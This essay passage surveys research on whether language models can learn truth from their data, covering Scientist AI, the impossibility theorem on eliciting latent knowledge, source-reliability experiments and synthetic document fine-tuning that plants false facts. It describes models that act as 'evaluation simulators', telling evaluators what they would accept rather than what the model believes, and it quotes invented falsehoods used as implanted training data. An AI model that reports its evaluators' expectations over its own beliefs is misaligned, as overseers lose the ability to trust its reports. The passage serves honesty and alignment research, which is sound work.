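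No full version of Scientist AI exists yet. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Under the formal design, most of the data would be claims that nobody has verified, although Patriquin describes a model built on demonstrably true and false statements. The design also calls for training the Predictor from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide early evidence on whether the approach improves accuracy.

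### Whether sorting already takes judgement

The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, which leaves the design open to the objection that it is circular. If a program has to separate facts from claims before training starts, it seems to need the judgement that the system is supposed to acquire.

The program does not have to decide whether a statement is true, because it files nearly everything as a claim. Filing a false statement as a fact is also a much worse mistake than filing a true one as a claim. When a true statement is filed as a claim, the system loses some evidence but can recover the truth from other records. If the program files a false statement as a fact, the posterior gives it a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower that. Filing statements as claims by default avoids most of these permanent errors.

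How much judgement a machine still needs depends on the kind of record. It can rerun a computation or check a formal proof without knowing anything about the world. To work out who said what, it must understand language well, especially irony and nested quotations, but it needn't judge whether the content is true. Measurements are harder. Bengio and colleagues include observations from medical studies among their factual data, but a reader of a published study sees only what the researchers say they observed. If a machine recorded a hoax preprint's table of invented patients as a measurement, it would permanently treat false data as fact. Recording all such tables as claims would avoid this, but would leave few facts against which to judge the rest.

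The same problem arises in one of the paper's own examples, which states "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although no single instrument reading establishes it. Elsewhere the paper treats published scientific theories as claims, but it allows designers to give some scientific statements factual status. Someone therefore has to decide which statements and instruments to trust. The default resolves the objection for most of the web, but not for this core of trusted data. People could choose that core, much as they already decide which thermometers to include in a weather service, so the need for it does not show that the sorting requires a general AI.

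### Truthful and honest answers

A system might judge its data well and still give answers that do not match its judgements. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a system to report what it believes, including about things its trainers cannot see. "Latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, representing a system's beliefs as a causal model of the world that gives a probability for each possible answer.

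Their definitions separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the system's own model. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally repeat a mistaken offside call, which is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen, whose calls are always correct, have taken bribes. If he overrules them and disallows a good goal, his decision is also honest but not truthful. If he thought the goal was offside but allowed it to please the crowd, his decision would be truthful but dishonest.

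This idea of honesty is narrower than the one behind Scientist AI. Friedl and colleagues consider systems that assert a single best guess, so a system that gives sunshine a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% would both honestly answer "sunny". Scientist AI would report the probability. A system can also be honest in the narrower sense while holding unreasonable beliefs, whereas the Predictor has to match what the evidence supports.

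Rewarding true answers seems like a natural way to train honesty, but trainers can reward only what they can check. A referee who gains from every correct call does best by reporting whatever he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information will always guess correctly, so its honest answers will also be true.

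### The weather reporter and the impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Each report gives temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the system can infer it. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they have to infer for themselves whether an answer about sunshine is right.

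To make the example concrete, suppose the developers assume that warm, dry days are sunny, and that this is correct for every report used in training. The system has learned a more detailed model of the weather. Later it receives a report of a warm, dry day with a wind speed that usually goes with thick cloud. Two policies that gave identical answers in training now differ:

| | Training report | Later report |
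|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | sunny | overcast |
| Developers' best guess | sunny | sunny |
| System's best guess | sunny | overcast |
| Answer from an honest system | sunny | overcast |
| Answer from an evaluation simulator | sunny | sunny |

An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer its evaluators would consider true. If the evaluators are right throughout training, the simulator behaves the same way as an honest system and earns the same reward, so neither its behaviour nor the feedback distinguishes the two. The impossibility theorem builds on this. If the evaluators would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method does not favour any one of the systems that perform perfectly in training, the method may produce the simulator. It therefore cannot guarantee an honest system, even with perfect feedback.

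Friedl and colleagues also describe a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every training label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer thinks it is. These predictions differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is when an honest verdict from the model would be most useful.

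Feedback with predictable mistakes is worse. If evaluators grade 100 answers and get five wrong because they share a misconception, a well-informed honest system scores 95, while a simulator that has learned the misconception scores 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that when feedback contains such mistakes, every system that performs optimally in all situations is a simulator, under conditions that hold for almost all environments of the kind they study. Random errors do less damage because a simulator cannot predict them and so gains no advantage.

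Greater capability does not remove the problem. The theorem covers systems that perform optimally in every situation, which is a higher standard than matching people. A system that models the world better may also model its evaluators better, so general AI could judge its data very well and still tell people what they would have concluded without its help.

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, and Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. The results fit Scientist AI imperfectly, because human verdicts do not determine its Predictor's reward. The Predictor's ideal loss has a single minimum, the posterior for every question, which in theory rules out a simulator. But real training could test only a sample of questions, and a model that predicts what trusted sources would say might fit that sample as well as one that predicts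 what is true.

Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge. The Explainer has to put hidden statements into words, and the probabilities of those statements feed into the answer, so an explanation that does not support its conclusion should increase the loss. This check could still miss beliefs that the network holds in a form it cannot put into words.

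### What the theorem leaves open

The result assumes that the training method doesn't favor any system over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favor some, often those that are simpler or closer to what a network has already learned. Reporting an estimate directly may be simpler than predicting how an evaluator would judge the same report. But a model trained on billions of human opinions may already be good at predicting evaluators' judgments. The theorem proves that a simulator is possible but doesn't show how likely it is.

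Better evaluators can also reduce the problem. New instruments can let developers check answers they previously had to take on trust, just as a telescope let Johann Galle observe Neptune in 1846, when astronomers had only inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. If a machine can verify every possible answer, as with formal proofs, the evaluator makes no mistakes outside training and the theorem does not apply. No comparable checker exists for questions such as whether a vaccine's developers rushed it.

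Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and *C* measures how much training can increase that share. They argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In a rough illustration, a guardrail must wrongly approve a chatbot's messages 100 times for each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If each error had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of all 10,000 errors occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

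The theorem does not assume independence, and the illustration offers little reassurance about evaluation simulators, because their errors all follow from one rule. If 1 in 100 Predictors followed such a rule, the chance of the whole set of errors would be 1 in 100. In practice, neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly. The bound also concerns harmful outcomes, and a system could give people the answers they expect on thousands of historical questions without causing harm.

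The theorem does not cover methods that look inside a model, because they do not depend only on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, to provide feedback during training. If researchers could read the weather reporter's estimate of sunshine from its internal activations, they could reward it for reporting that estimate, without knowing whether the sun had shone. Some researchers try to read such estimates with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. They would still have to find the right signal, since a capable model may contain estimates of both the sunshine and what the developers think about it. The two estimates agree on every training report, so researchers can tell them apart only in cases where the developers are wrong and somebody else knows it.

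## Training experiments with contradictory data and unreliable sources

The pretraining loss has no term for truth, but ordinary training could still favour true statements if they are easier to predict than false ones. For example, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can predict thousands of correct answers, but it must memorise each careless mistake separately because such mistakes follow no rule. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this idea by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and a later revision withdrew several of its claims after better measurements.

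### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

For the main experiment, a program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions in English. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error, so the model could not tell from frequency which solution was right.

In one version of the data, the errors were random. The correct answer to 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, and the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In another, the errors were coherent, meaning that a single false rule produced all the wrong answers to problems of one type. Under the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, for example, the answer to the same problem becomes 2x + 5, and every other problem with brackets goes wrong in the same way.

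Measuring which solution a model prefers is harder than it looks. Most earlier studies compared the correct answer with one wrong answer and counted how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability. Suppose that half the solutions in the data are correct and that the errors take five equally likely forms. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives 0.5 to the truth and 0.1 to each falsehood. It wins every pairwise comparison, although it gives falsehood as much probability in total as truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the false answers that the error-making program could have produced, an average of 12 per problem:

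share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false*ᵢ*))

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 50%. A model that copies frequencies stays at 50% however many forms the errors take, so only a share above 50% indicates a preference for the truth.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairwise wins for the truth | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
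| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When errors were random, the largest of these models had a modest preference for correct answers, nine percentage points above neutral. The pairwise test made it look about four times as large. Small models also assign some probability to wrong answers that never occur in their data, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred false answers. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without errors, the 3.5-million-parameter model still assigned the correct answer a probability of only 64.1%, against 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. On a second set of contradictory problems, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters, and the correct answer's share reached 59.4% at 86 million, close to the first result.

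Against one false rule, no model tended to give the correct solutions higher probability. The shares fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. For solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. This is expected if reports alone cannot settle a yes-or-no question, since nothing else in the data showed which rule was true.

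The model's preference then depended on frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. Correct answers did better against random errors. With four random errors for every correct solution, correct answers would have a 20% share if the model simply copied frequencies, but their share was 36.1% in the 86-million-parameter model.

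Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by taking paragraphs from Wikipedia and replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Their training data contained no other information about France, and a model also trained on other sources, such as an atlas, might have done better.

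### What makes an error easy to reject

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A learner looking for the shortest description of its data should prefer a compact true theory to a long list of unrelated mistakes, and this preference should grow stronger as the false theory gets more complicated. He built two experiments to demonstrate this, but both failed. He now presents them as negative controls that show how a flawed measurement can produce an apparent effect.

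One experiment increased the number of false rules, with one picked at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, which was the central evidence in the first version of the paper, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, the pairwise score reached 90.1% while the share fell to 38.7%. The extra rules only divided the false probability among more answers.

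The other experiment used a single false rule of growing complexity. The rule multiplied *a* by *b* and then added a number from a table with *L* entries, chosen by the remainder when *a* is divided by *L*. As *L* rose from 1 to 64, the 86-million-parameter model's measured preference for the truth rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when the true answer was compared only with the one false answer in the data. When the true answer was compared with every answer the table could produce, the preference was 55.6% at *L* = 1 and 51.3% at *L* = 64. The model had not learned the longer tables, so it spread its probability over many possible entries. This left less probability on the one false answer, which made the preference for truth look stronger in the narrower comparison.

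The simplest version of this rule, with *L* = 1, is an exception to the earlier result. It is coherent because it adds the same number every time, yet models of every size preferred the truth. Unlike the other false rules, it corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception. So the claim that models do not reject coherent errors does not always hold.

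A third design gave a clearer answer. Krestnikov fixed the set of possible wrong answers, about 17 or 18 for each arithmetic problem, and varied only how the data chose among them. He used larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems:

| How the data chose the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula too complicated for the models to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
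| By the sum of two or three digits in the problem | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

How easily a model rejects an error depends on whether it can predict the error. An error that follows a hidden formula is no harder to reject than a random one if the model cannot learn the formula. If the choice of answer depends on one visible digit, the model can learn the pattern easily, and the correct answer loses its advantage.

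The figures below 50% do not show that the models came to believe the falsehoods. In the one-digit condition, the 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a probability of 65.1% when Krestnikov compared it only with the false answer that the formula selected. The model put the rest of the false probability on other wrong answers, so it may have been less sure of its arithmetic. The results he saved are not enough to tell whether the model believed the falsehoods or was just less sure.

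### Learning whom to trust

Nothing in these experiments told the model where a solution came from. On the web, a reader can often see the source, and may know from experience that one site is more accurate than another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can acquire such experience in training and apply it to new statements. They fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available language model, in its 2.8-billion-parameter version:

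1. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases. The model read definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (she was a queen).
2. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did, so an alias defined as Socrates might belong to somebody who had lived in the United Kingdom.
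3. In a second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases with both tags, but no questions or answers about them.
4. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and checked how often the replies fitted the definitions.

The model's replies matched definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant, and it held over 20 repetitions with different aliases and tags. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage of training changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed it to do that.

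Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Its loss on both kinds of definition was nearly the same, so it had learned to reproduce both equally well, but it relied more on one kind when answering. So a model can judge its data during plain training somewhat more than the uniform rule suggests, because each sentence's effect depends on what the weights already contain.

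When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition agreed with the answers it had seen, much as a reader might accept a bad article because it appeared in a good journal. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, and it did not recur when they merged the two stages.

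The model also doesn't seem to have kept a record of each claim's source. After training on definitions in the usual order, with the tag before the alias, a probe of the model's activations could not identify which tag an alias had carried. The model probably weighted definitions by their source's reliability during training, rather than retrieving the source later. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so the result depends partly on how the text presents the source.

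Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from how training changes the weights. Before the second stage, definitions with the reliable tag already tended to push the weights in a direction closer to that of the matching questions and answers than definitions with the unreliable tag did. Why this happens remains unclear. They first noticed the effect in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, but a much smaller network trained from scratch only on lists of numbers also showed it weakly. That network was narrow, which counts against premise 3 of the common claim, at least for the simplest kind of source judgement.

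Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, measured a similar ability with clearer numbers. They invented 60 chatbots and fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of them from two fictitious publications, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description without a source that agreed with one of the publications. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

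| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | How often the model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

A reader who has to give one answer, and knows nothing else about the chatbot, should choose the more reliable publication every time, even though it was right only three times out of four. The model came close to doing so, at 92%. However, it only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to behave as the more reliable publication described, the early results were inconclusive.

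In both studies, models learned to rely on a source when it agreed with other training data, either questions and answers or descriptions without a source. Reports alone provide no such reference for comparison. If the reference data were wrong, the same process would teach a model to rely on the wrong source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could have this effect.

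Working out that a source is reliable is a kind of abduction, or inference to the best explanation. A reader sees that a website's statements keep turning out right and concludes that it is reliable, because that would explain the pattern. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can make such inferences from facts learned in training but absent from their context. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which always replies in German, but on no sample conversations. They then put German replies in the model's context, as if it had written them, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, up from 49% without the replies.

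The model failed with the other two chatbots, one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers and one that preferred words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three. Imran and colleagues suggest that abduction could explain how models learn which sources to trust, but one success out of three is weak evidence for a general ability. A model that judges sources also has to notice errors, which are much harder to spot than replies in German.

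### Source addresses in pretraining

If models can learn from tags, developers could add actual tags to training data. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested this with biographies of invented people. One eighth of the text was useful biographies, with each person's details appearing 100 times. The rest was junk, covering so many people that the same person rarely appeared twice. The junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by up to a factor of 20. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what it meant, cut the loss to a factor of two. With the marker and 300 repetitions of the useful details, the loss disappeared.

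However, the junk in this experiment was junk because it was too rare to be worth memorising, not because it was false. A propaganda site that repeats the same few stories would look useful by this standard. The result therefore shows that a model can learn which sources repeat their claims, but not that it can learn which sources are accurate.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested marking ordinary training text with its web domain, such as wikipedia.org. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, did this for the first 90% of training and left the domains out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. On TruthfulQA, a test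 built around common misconceptions, adding the domains raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, though training the ordinary model on 240 billion tokens also raised it to 37.8%. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every web address with a meaningless code, the average was still 56.7%. The codes removed anything the model could infer from a name like "wikipedia" but still showed which documents came from the same site, so the grouping alone was enough. They think the model may have used it to work out which sites were worth learning from, as Allen-Zhu and Li's model did, or simply to organise what it learned, without judging the sites' quality.

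The finished model did associate web addresses with better or worse answers. On a test of common sense, without worked examples, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6% when it began with the address of the message board 4chan. So the model had the knowledge to answer some of the questions it missed under the 4chan address. Predicting 4chan well includes predicting its mistakes, and a model can accurately represent a source's reliability without using that information to choose its own answers.

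In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found narrower benefits when they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with different labels. With full web addresses, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion, but only on tests that began with five worked examples. Without the examples, the gain almost vanished. Neither labels for topic and format nor scores for educational quality, the study's closest equivalent to a credibility tag, sped up training. Adding the scores to the addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit. The text came from a collection already selected for educational value, so the documents may have differed too little in quality for the scores to help. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain from Gao's method, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

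Labels in training data can also make a model worse at continuing short unlabelled samples. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences from 32 artificial grammars. Some models were trained without labels, and others were told which grammar had produced each sequence for half of the data. When given the first five symbols of an unlabelled sequence to continue, a model trained without labels wrote a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two were about equal. The labelled model seems to have relied on the labels and learned less about recognising a grammar from a short sample. By analogy, a model that always saw the source in training might be worse at recognising a dubious source from a few unlabelled sentences, although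 Higuchi and colleagues did not test sources of differing reliability.

### From small models to large ones

Artificial data make these experiments possible. Krestnikov could calculate a neutral value because he knew every error his program could make, whereas nobody can list all the false continuations of a real paragraph. When he used Wikipedia paragraphs that contained a single name, there were about 2,800 possible substitutes for it, and even a model trained on unaltered text gave the original name only 5.6% of the probability. Because the aliases and tags were random, Pythia could not have learned about them beforehand.

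Positive results from such experiments carry over to large models better than negative ones. If a small network can learn to favour a reliable tag, the ability does not require general intelligence, although its strength on real text remains unknown. A larger model might still succeed where a three-billion-parameter model fails to reject a false rule. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The shares he measured hardly changed between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, so there is no sign that size alone would help, but this is only a sevenfold range, and those models were trained on less than half of their data.

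Krestnikov's artificial data also isolated each falsehood, so nothing else in the problems depended on whether a(b + c) equals ab + c. On the web, somebody who used that rule would produce invoices that didn't add up and programs that failed their tests, and a model trained on text about those failures would have evidence against the rule. One of his variants, which added chained verification to the problems, raised the pairwise score against coherent errors, but he did not measure the share. Real falsehoods can also have an advantage that his lacked, since people may repeat a popular myth far more often than they correct it.

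The models rejected errors they could not predict, and a more capable model can predict more errors, so it might reject fewer of them. It may learn which mistakes a certain website makes or which myths people repeat about vaccines, and this lowers its loss just as learning the facts does. Judging sources well requires the same knowledge, but stored as claim records, and the pretraining loss rewards storing it that way only where doing so helps predict the next token.

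## Training experiments with false documents

Language models can often recognise a false document when asked whether it is true. Researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning to test whether a model also uses this ability while training on such documents. They have one language model write thousands of news reports, textbook passages and forum threads that all present an invented claim as true. They then fine-tune a second model to predict these texts and question it about the claim.

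### How deeply false facts take hold

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one fact at a time. For each fact they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
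| Event the original data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

In these experiments, a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true. Belief depth is the extent to which a planted fact works like knowledge from pretraining. Slocum and colleagues measured it by testing generality, robustness and internal representation. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance. Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge, such as a warning that the model has just been trained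 on something false, or a debate with another model that points out contradictions. Internal representation is whether the planted fact resembles a true statement in the model's activations, which the researchers tested with probes.

Facts from the three more plausible grades mostly did well on all of these tests. In debates, the models often cited details from the invented documents to try to convince their opponent. A stricter probe could still separate most planted facts from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones. Longer reasoning made little difference. On the cake question, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Models changed position during their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

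Belief in the egregious false facts was brittle. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So a model's existing knowledge gives it some protection against false documents. The probability that the model gave to the false version of a fact before this training predicted much of the variation in how well it adopted the fact, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most measures.

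The results were about the same whether the documents attributed the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models did learn to favour a reliable tag, but only after other training data had shown which one was reliable.

Slocum and colleagues planted six of the false facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The larger models believed them as strongly as the smaller ones, or more strongly. If greater complexity alone made a system judge its data while learning, the larger models should have believed them less, at least over this range of sizes.

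### Documents that announce their own falsity

The researchers then made the falsehoods much easier to spot by opening every document with a statement that it was synthetic and had been inserted into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were untrue, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the contents were false. Yet training on the documents implanted the plausible facts about as well as before, and only belief in the egregious facts weakened.

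Mayne and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Negation Neglect*. One of their invented claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They used about 10,000 documents that elaborated on the story, including forum threads, with warnings before and after each document that none of it had happened. After training on documents with warnings, the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B treated the invented claims as true in an average of 88.6% of its answers, up from 2.5% before training. Without warnings the figure was 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

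In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) notes that models readily follow such warnings when they read similar documents in context. He also reports that Mayne and colleagues found the same problem with behaviour. Models trained on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopted the misconduct at nearly the same rate as models trained on unlabelled examples. Penman's own tests used four sets of documents and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Models trained with warnings described the planted content as fictional in 0% to 22% of their answers, compared with 1% to 30% for models trained without warnings, so the warnings had no visible benefit.

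Slocum and colleagues did block the belief when they replaced the documents with conversations, each opening with an instruction that stated the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer believed the facts. They suggest that a role-playing part of the model had absorbed the changes. The model may also not have needed to store the false facts, because it could copy them from the instruction. But the longer disclaimer also summarised the false story and didn't block the belief, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

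### What a training step does with a warning

The loss has no term for truth, so a training step doesn't include any check of whether the document is true. A warning that the story is false is more text for the model to predict, and it is also context for predicting the story that follows.

Training pushes a model harder towards text it finds less likely. The network gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually followed, the gradient of the loss, −log *p*, with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1, so training pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is 0.1 for a token given a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one given 0.01. A sceptical reader does roughly the opposite and learns least from the claims that are hardest to believe. Egregiously false claims still need more documents,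 presumably because they start from a much lower probability and conflict with more of what the model has already learned.

At least two kinds of change would lower the loss on the Sheeran documents. The model could learn that texts with such warnings describe Sheeran winning a race, which would leave its knowledge of the Olympics intact, or it could learn that he actually won. The training documents fit both changes, but the two lead to different answers when later questions come without the warning. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found that models tend to represent the claim as true. A solution that respects the warnings exists, but it is unstable, and further fine-tuning eventually leads the model away from it.

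The cause of this tendency is unclear. Penman suggests that the warnings may contain too few tokens compared with the story. One of Slocum's results counts somewhat against this, since a preamble of several sentences protected against the plausible facts no better than a single sentence did.

The gap between reading and training extends beyond falsehoods. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) describes models that fail to reverse a relation they were fine-tuned on, or to draw simple logical conclusions from it. Models can generalise more flexibly when the same information is in context. Applying a warning to the story beside it also requires an inference. A model can make that inference while composing an answer, but in training it only has to predict the next token. Lampinen and Chaudhry improved fine-tuning by having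 models draw inferences in context and adding those inferences to the training data.

If training mainly makes a document's own words more probable, correcting a false sentence should work better than putting a warning next to it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, provide some evidence for this from real posts about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people, and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts turned this into more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them or on unrelated text, and then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires:

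| Training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Unrelated text | 1 of 36 |

Of the twelve prompts, the ten that did not mention arson produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. The models often dropped the inflated number but kept the story of the arrests. When Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording produced claims of arrests even alongside the correct figure of 24. A correction therefore has to change the false description, not just the number. The number of false assertions varied widely between training runs, from 2 to 8 out of 12.

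### Repeating a falsehood without believing it

High belief rates may exaggerate how much a model's beliefs have changed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that planted beliefs could be role-play or could appear in only some contexts. Several later experiments found this kind of gap.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, ranging from small slips to nonsense. The trained models gave similarly wrong answers in their own words, but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. However, the trained falsehoods became harder to distinguish from the truth with a probe, so it is not obvious which measure shows what the model believes.

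They then planted false versions of 12 recent facts using two sets of training answers. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They left these instructions out of the training data. Both sets taught models to state the falsehood, but the set based on a coherent world usually displaced the true fact more completely in the models' activations. Krestnikov's small models also had more trouble rejecting errors that followed a consistent rule.

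The models that kept more of the true fact also gave more misaligned answers, meaning harmful or otherwise concerning replies to unrelated questions. For the models trained on plain assertions, the correlation between surviving belief in the truth and misaligned answers was 0.96 on one set of questions, excluding an outlier about Pluto. In the mathematics experiment, misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this happens because what a model states conflicts with what it represents as true. The correlation doesn't prove this explanation, because the datasets also differed in wording and absurdity, but it does suggest that training a model to contradict what it knows can do damage beyond a single wrong answer.

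Tian and Rizoiu found that a model's direct answers can also be poor predictors of its decisions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact, and trained control models on the true versions. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a guessing game with eight city cards, a fixed program chose a card based on a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with the control models.

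A model could also choose the false capital in a game while still preferring the true one when asked directly. This happened in 12 of the 18 games in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model switched from the true capital to the false one after training on half as many statements.

*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes a similar problem at the safety laboratory Apollo Research. Models could recall a planted fact when asked, but often ignored it in tasks where it mattered. This seems to conflict with the generality that Slocum and colleagues measured. Differences in how varied the training documents are and how closely they match the task may partly explain the conflict. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, the models answered direct questions much the same way, but used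 the fact far less in indirect reasoning. Højmark and Scheurer got better results by writing documents closer to the task. Repetition can therefore change how a model answers a question, but getting the model to use the fact seems to require documents that connect the claim to many other things.

### When true statements compete

Unlike pretraining, these experiments train a model on 40,000 documents about one invented claim, with none that contradict it. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training sometimes made their models bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this without greatly weakening the belief. But those pages were a random sample of the web, so few would have disputed the claim.

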